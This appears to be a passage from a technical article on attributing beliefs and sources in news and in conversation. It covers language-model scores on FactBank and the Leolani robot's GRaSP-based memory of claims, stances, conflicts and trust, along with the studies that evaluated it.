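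Van Meersbergen and colleagues estimate that an average news article mentions about 200 events, so filters are essential. Selecting two participants leaves only the events they share, while selecting two stories shows both stories.

### Language models and other people's beliefs

Large language models can attempt the whole task from written instructions. Murzaku and Rambow tested seven of them on FactBank in February 2025. One of their examples is "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers". The correct answer is that the company presents the phasing out as true and the author takes no position on it.

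In the more successful of two set-ups, a small model trained on FactBank first found the events. The large model then had to name the sources and label what each one believed. An answer counted only if the source, the event and the label were all correct. The scores are F1:

| Model | All sources | Author only | Nested sources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.0 | 77.6 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.4 | 77.6 | 21.4 |
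| o1 | 70.3 | 78.9 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 73.2 | 22.9 |
| o3-mini | 65.5 | 75.2 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.5 | 65.3 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.8 | 66.0 | 19.9 |

The previous best system, a smaller model trained specifically for the task, scored 69.5 overall and 76.6 for the author. Three of the seven models beat its overall score without such training. But all of them did badly on nested sources, which GRaSP needs to separate a newspaper from the people it quotes.

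Murzaku and Rambow examined DeepSeek R1's nested-source errors. In 123 cases the model chose the wrong source, often the author instead of the person quoted. NewsReader makes the same mistake when it misses a verb. Another 150 errors were about which words counted as events, and only 53 involved a wrong judgment about belief. The low score therefore partly reflects FactBank's complicated rules about events, and doesn't mean that the model misunderstood three-quarters of the quotations.

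All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025. The much stronger models released since would probably score higher, though any model that works from instructions alone may still lose points on FactBank's conventions.

Training on annotated text can make up for a model's small size. Mor-Lan and colleagues trained fairly small models to mark factual statements in news, the sources cited for them and details such as whether the source was an expert or a witness. Gemma 2 9B did best, with an average F1 of 0.73 across the categories. RoBERTa, a far smaller model from 2019, reached 0.70. The human annotators agreed on the source with a kappa of 0.88, so sources again seem to be among the easier things for people to identify. In the Israeli study, Goldin and colleagues found that standard GPT models were poor at deciding which claims deserved a fact-check, and that Hebrew models trained on the annotated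 sentences were much more accurate.

Confusing a report with an endorsement also causes problems when AI systems write the text. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines an automatic judge that checked the output of a group of AI agents for false statements. When one agent reported a teammate's mistaken claim, the judge could count the mistake as the reporting agent's own. An attribution node for the teammate would separate the teammate's claim from the reporting agent's own claims.

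*OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, also labels beliefs that nobody in a story states. In one story, Emma keeps coughing at lunch, and her father says she must have a frog in her throat. The benchmark records both his remark and Emma's unspoken conclusion that he doesn't really think so. A program that looks only for verbs such as "say" would record that he believes there is a frog. For each belief, the benchmark labels who holds it, whether it is true and how the holder came by it, for example by perception or inference.

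## How does the robot Leolani use GRaSP?

Leolani (Hawaiian for "voice of an angel") is a Pepper, a humanoid robot with cameras and microphones, which the Amsterdam group programmed to learn from conversation. It asks people about themselves and their surroundings, and its software stores their answers in GRaSP along with what the cameras detect. Two people can contradict each other, as sources in the news can, and the camera data can contradict them both.

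*Leolani* (Vossen, Baez and colleagues, 2018) starts from the premise that people and machines both make mistakes, and should recognise this and say so when they work together. For example, a robot talking with an injured child could rely on what the child says about the injury or on what its own camera shows. The conversation might have to be different with a doctor.

To handle such cases, they use theory of mind, a term from psychology by which they mean the awareness, which children develop at some stage, that other people's knowledge, beliefs and perceptions may be untrue or differ from their own. The roboticist Brian Scassellati had already argued that humanoid robots need this awareness and worked on the visual skills that support it, such as detecting eyes and gaze direction. Vossen and colleagues add language and a memory of what each person said.

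### From articles to conversations

In Leolani's version of GRaSP, a chat replaces the news article, and a turn (one person's utterance) replaces the sentence. Chats and turns are both events in SEM, so they have participants and a time. The software identifies the speaker by face and records that person as the source.

Camera detections count as mentions too. When the robot recognises Bram's face, it links the record of Bram to that detection, as it does to everything people have said about him. The object detector runs all the time, but the software stores an object only once somebody refers to it.

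Claims are also represented differently. In 2017 a claim was a small named graph, while in the 2018 paper it is a node with separate links to a subject, a predicate and an object.

Finding the source is easier than in news, where software has to spot a verb such as "said". But if the robot mistakes Selene for Lenka, it files everything Selene says under Lenka's name. Reported speech also remains a problem. The 2018 examples link each mention directly to the speaker and use only one of GRaSP's two relations for sources. If Bram says "Lenka thinks it will rain", the examples don't show where Lenka's view would go.

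### Is Bram laughing?

Vossen and colleagues explain the model with a disagreement about a man called Bram. Lenka tells the robot "Bram is laughing". The software creates a record for the laugh and a claim with the laugh as subject, "has actor" as predicate and Bram as object. It links characters 0 to 16 of Lenka's turn to this claim and adds an attribution node with her stance.

Selene then says "No, Bram is not laughing". The software derives the same claim from her sentence, so it adds only a second mention and her denial. Finally, Lenka agrees with Selene, and the software adds a third mention and Lenka's new stance.

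| Words | Source | Stance on "Bram is laughing" |
|---|---|---|
| "Bram is laughing" | Lenka | confirms, uncertain, surprised |
| "No, Bram is not laughing" | Selene | denies, certain |
| "Yes, you are right" | Lenka | denies, certain |

The graph now holds one claim and three stances. It keeps Lenka's first stance, so a user can see that she changed her mind.

This example is difficult for the software, however, because the 2018 system detects certainty and emotion from the text alone, and the words "Bram is laughing" express neither doubt nor surprise. To detect them, it would need a phrase such as "I think", or an extra module that analyses the speaker's voice or face. "Yes, you are right" mentions neither Bram nor laughing, so the software also has to work out what Lenka is agreeing with.

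The printed timestamps are also too coarse, because all three turns have only the date, 12 May 2018. The turn numbers put Lenka's two statements in order, but Selene's statement belongs to a separate chat, so the graph can't show that Selene spoke between them. That timing is the only sign that she changed Lenka's mind.

Vossen and colleagues then suggest that a facial-expression detector could add that Bram looks sad. They would store "sad" as the value of the face detection, in the same position as "surprised", which describes Lenka's own feeling. Read the same way, the triple would attribute the sadness to the camera rather than to Bram.

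### How the graph drives the conversation

After each statement, the software queries the graph and uses the result to choose the robot's next remark. Some remarks are questions about information missing from the graph. The group wrote a small ontology, "Nice to meet You", that lists the kinds of things one can know about a person, such as a name, an origin, a job and interests. When Selene introduces herself, the software finds that her origin is missing, so Leolani asks where she is from. She says Mexico, and the robot replies that it now knows one person from there.

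Leolani also remarks on apparent conflicts. Lenka tells Leolani that Bram likes romantic films. After she leaves, Bram arrives and says he likes science fiction films. A query for what Bram likes then returns two answers instead of the expected one, so the robot says it is surprised and repeats both statements with their sources.

But there is no conflict, because Bram can like both. The 2018 paper notes that several answers to one question may contradict or complement each other. To tell these cases apart, the software needs information about which properties can have only one value.

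*A communicative robot to learn about us and the world* (Vossen, Baez Santamaria and colleagues, 2019) defines a "cardinality conflict" as two statements that can't both be true because the property allows only one value. For example, Karla can't have been born in both France and Japan. A "negation conflict" is a direct denial, such as "Karla does not live in Paris", and the software can detect it without any information about the property.

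*Knowledge acquisition for dialogue agents using reinforcement learning on graph representations* (Baez Santamaria, Wang and Vossen, 2024) illustrates a cardinality conflict with the reply "I heard Karla lives in Amsterdam, not in Paris". A person usually has one home at a time, but people move. Unless the software records when each statement was true, it will treat a change of address as a contradiction.

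Even when the conflict is real, the 2019 version of the robot only reports it. Vossen and colleagues leave it to a future version to consult DBpedia or a trustworthy person, and eventually to make its own judgment.

### "I believe her"

In another of the 2018 dialogues, Bram asks where Lenka is from. Leolani answers that Lenka said she is from Serbia. Bram then asks whether the robot believes her. The software looks for any recorded doubt or denial of the statement, finds none, and answers "I believe her".

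Lenka is a good source on where she comes from, but the software checks only whether anyone has objected to her claim, and perhaps nobody else has ever discussed it with the robot. A confident lie told to Leolani in private would also pass this test. The claim that Bram is laughing would fail because the graph contains both doubt and denials about it.

The 2019 version gives each person a trust score based on how much they have talked to the robot, how much it has learned from them and how many conflicts they have caused. The score at least draws on more than one statement, but it could penalize an honest person who corrects other people's mistakes, because every correction creates a conflict.

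### The cat that became a rabbit

Leolani's camera detects a cat, and the robot tells Bram that it has just seen one. Bram says the animal is a rabbit. The software relabels the image, and if the robot sees the animal again, the label "rabbit" overrides "cat" even when the detector gives "cat" the higher score. When Selene later asks whether Leolani has ever seen a cat, the robot says no.

Bram may well be right, but the paper's premise is that people make mistakes too. GRaSP could keep both the camera's label and Bram's, just as it keeps Lenka's and Selene's views of the laugh. The robot could then say that it detected a cat and that Bram called it a rabbit. By replacing the label, the software discards the kind of disagreement that the group designed GRaSP to preserve.

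The dialogue contains a second error. Bram says "I like this rabbit", but when Selene asks who likes rabbits, the robot answers that Bram does and names him as the source, though he spoke about only one animal. The 2019 paper explains how such errors arise. The first version had a single record for each type of object, so anything said about one chair applied to every chair.

Vossen and colleagues address this by recording the context of each encounter. When someone switches the robot on, it notes the time, scans the people and objects around it and compares them with earlier scans. If it finds Tom, two chairs and two laptops, as it did before in Armando's office, it concludes that it is back there and that these are the same chairs. If only Tom and one chair match, and there is an unfamiliar potted plant, it asks where it is. It treats objects in a new place as new unless somebody says otherwise,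 so two people can each say "this is my chair" in different rooms without causing a conflict.

### Does Leolani have a theory of mind?

The 2018 paper defines theory of mind as including the awareness that other people's beliefs may differ from one's own and may be untrue. The graph represents differences between people well. Lenka and Selene can disagree about Bram, and neither stance overwrites the other. The graph represents differences between a person and the robot less well, because in the rabbit dialogue the robot defers to the person over its own observation.

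False beliefs are harder to represent because the software needs some account of what is true, and a negation conflict shows only that two people disagree.

The graph also records what people say, which isn't always what they believe. When Lenka says "Yes, you are right", she may have looked at Bram again, or she may just want to end the argument. Either way, the software stores a denial marked as certain. It could treat statements as evidence of belief and weigh them, but it would need rules for politeness, jokes and lies, which GRaSP doesn't supply.

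People never state many of their beliefs. Suppose Bram puts his keys on a table and leaves the room, and Selene moves them to a drawer. A child with a theory of mind expects Bram to look on the table. A robot could record both positions of the keys, but the graph would not show where Bram thinks they are. The software would have to infer this from what he saw and missed.

In their 2024 paper, Baez Santamaria and colleagues use the word "belief" even more freely, describing the agent's own beliefs as the claims users have made, including contradictory ones. These claims are better understood as a record of testimony from which the agent has yet to form a belief.

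### From separate chats to an episodic memory

*EMISSOR* (Báez Santamaría, Baier and colleagues, 2021) presents a platform for recording whole encounters. The platform stores sound, images and text as parallel streams on a common timeline. People or programs can mark a segment of any stream, such as a face in an image or a name in a sentence, and link it to a record in the graph. The paper calls the result an episodic knowledge graph because it accumulates what the robot learns and records which encounter each piece of information came from.

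The platform uses GRaSP to link segments to records and to store the stances of different sources. Unlike the 2018 examples, it also has a timeline and allows several labels per segment, each with its own source and time. The timeline could show that Selene spoke before Lenka changed her mind, and the same image could keep both "cat" from the detector and "rabbit" from Bram.

In one scenario, a man called Carl tells Leolani that he can't find his pillbox. The robot sees it under the table and tells him, and Carl confirms that he has found it. Before the robot speaks, the graph shows that Leolani knows where the box is and Carl doesn't. It includes Carl's lack of knowledge because he said he couldn't find the box. The paper describes the design and leaves evaluation for later.

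*A modular architecture for creating multimodal agents* (Baier, Baez Santamaria and Vossen, 2022) describes a related platform that lets developers build an agent from interchangeable parts. The parts are connected through an "event bus", a shared queue of messages. A microphone posts a sound, a speech recogniser converts it to text and posts the text, and another program turns the text into triples for the graph. Developers can replace the speech recogniser without rewriting everything else.

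This version goes back to using named graphs for claims, as the 2019 paper did. It treats sensors as sources, but the only stance it records for them is a degree of certainty. It can therefore record how certain a camera's detection of Bram is, but it can no longer assign the camera an emotion such as sadness. The platform also asks people for permission to keep their data and deletes the record of the encounter if they refuse, which matters because nothing is otherwise deleted from the memory. The speaker's consent doesn't cover everyone in the graph, though, since Lenka can talk about Bram's taste in films while he is out of the room.

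### What the group measured

The 2018 paper contains no empirical evaluation. By 2019 the robot had collected 296 statements in 164 conversations with 26 people, but these were system tests, and Vossen and colleagues had not assessed their quality.

In *Evaluating Agent Interactions Through Episodic Knowledge Graphs*, Báez Santamaría, Vossen and Baier (2022) had three groups of students each talk to Leolani twice. The students knew in advance what kinds of sentences the robot could process, which favoured the robot. They gave the conversations an average overall rating of 2.73 out of 5. They rated the robot highest for being understandable (3.41) and lowest for being interesting (2.28).

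The transcripts show some of the reasons for this. After one student said "I like chatting", Leolani asked "What types of Instance like chatting do person or Instance usually like", because the software had filled a question template with labels from its ontology. It also stored "yes-candy" and "great-that-i" as things in the world. The six conversations produced 119 claims in 398 turns, about half of them spoken by the students. The ratings apply to the robot's replies and don't measure how many of those claims match what the students said.

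The study mainly tested whether the shape of the graph could replace human ratings. The best measure was sparseness, which reflects how well connected the graph is and had a correlation of 0.194 with the overall rating. USR, an existing automatic measure that uses a language model to assess whether a reply fits the conversation, reached 0.088. Báez Santamaría and colleagues conclude that their method matches human judgment better. Both correlations are weak, and six conversations are too few for the difference to be strong evidence.

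In the 2024 study, Baez Santamaria and colleagues investigated whether an agent can learn which kind of remark to make next. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. The actions were eight graph patterns, such as a gap or a conflict, and the reward was the change in some measure of the graph. They replaced human users with databases of facts about Harry Potter characters. The agent and these simulated users exchanged triples directly, so there were no speech recognition or parsing errors.

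They tested eight measures as goals. Learning settled into a stable pattern for five of them, all of which depend on the graph's size or structure, such as the number of triples or of links per node. It did not settle for the other three, which were the ratios of claims to triples, of perspectives to claims and of conflicts to claims. The last two matter most for GRaSP because they are meant to capture how diverse and how correct the agent's knowledge is. So the agent learned to enlarge and connect its graph, but it did not reliably learn to seek out other viewpoints or reduce contradictions.

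### Where language models come in

The first version of Leolani used hand-written rules to turn sentences into triples. *Knowledge-centered conversational agents with a drive to learn* (Báez Santamaría, 2024) lists five alternatives that the group has since built, including a fine-tuned version of the small language model BERT and a set of prompts for Llama 3. Leolani still uses GRaSP to store the mentions, sources and stances. The stances now include time, which could help Leolani deal with people who move house.

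The 2022 platform can also generate replies with Blenderbot, a language model trained to chat like a person. The group also had Blenderbot talk to Leolani for 298 turns. This yielded only six claims because Blenderbot kept repeating that it had a dog.

Baier, Báez Santamaría and Vossen (2025), in *A modular architecture for creating multimodal embodied agents*, describe the general problem as balancing flexibility, which lets an agent respond fluently in any situation, with control, which keeps its responses transparent and faithful to explicit goals. They use the episodic knowledge graph as a long-term memory that connects one encounter with the next and that people can inspect, whichever components handle the language.

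Vossen, Báez Santamaría and Baier propose a medical use for such a memory in *A Conversational Agent for Structured Diary Construction*. They describe an agent that builds a timeline of a person's life through conversation and asks for the information it still needs. The diary is meant to give medical researchers context about people's functioning and well-being. If a language model misinterprets an answer, the diary could attribute the mistake to the patient. EMISSOR's labels record which program produced each interpretation, so researchers can use them to trace the mistake to the program and check the patient's own words.
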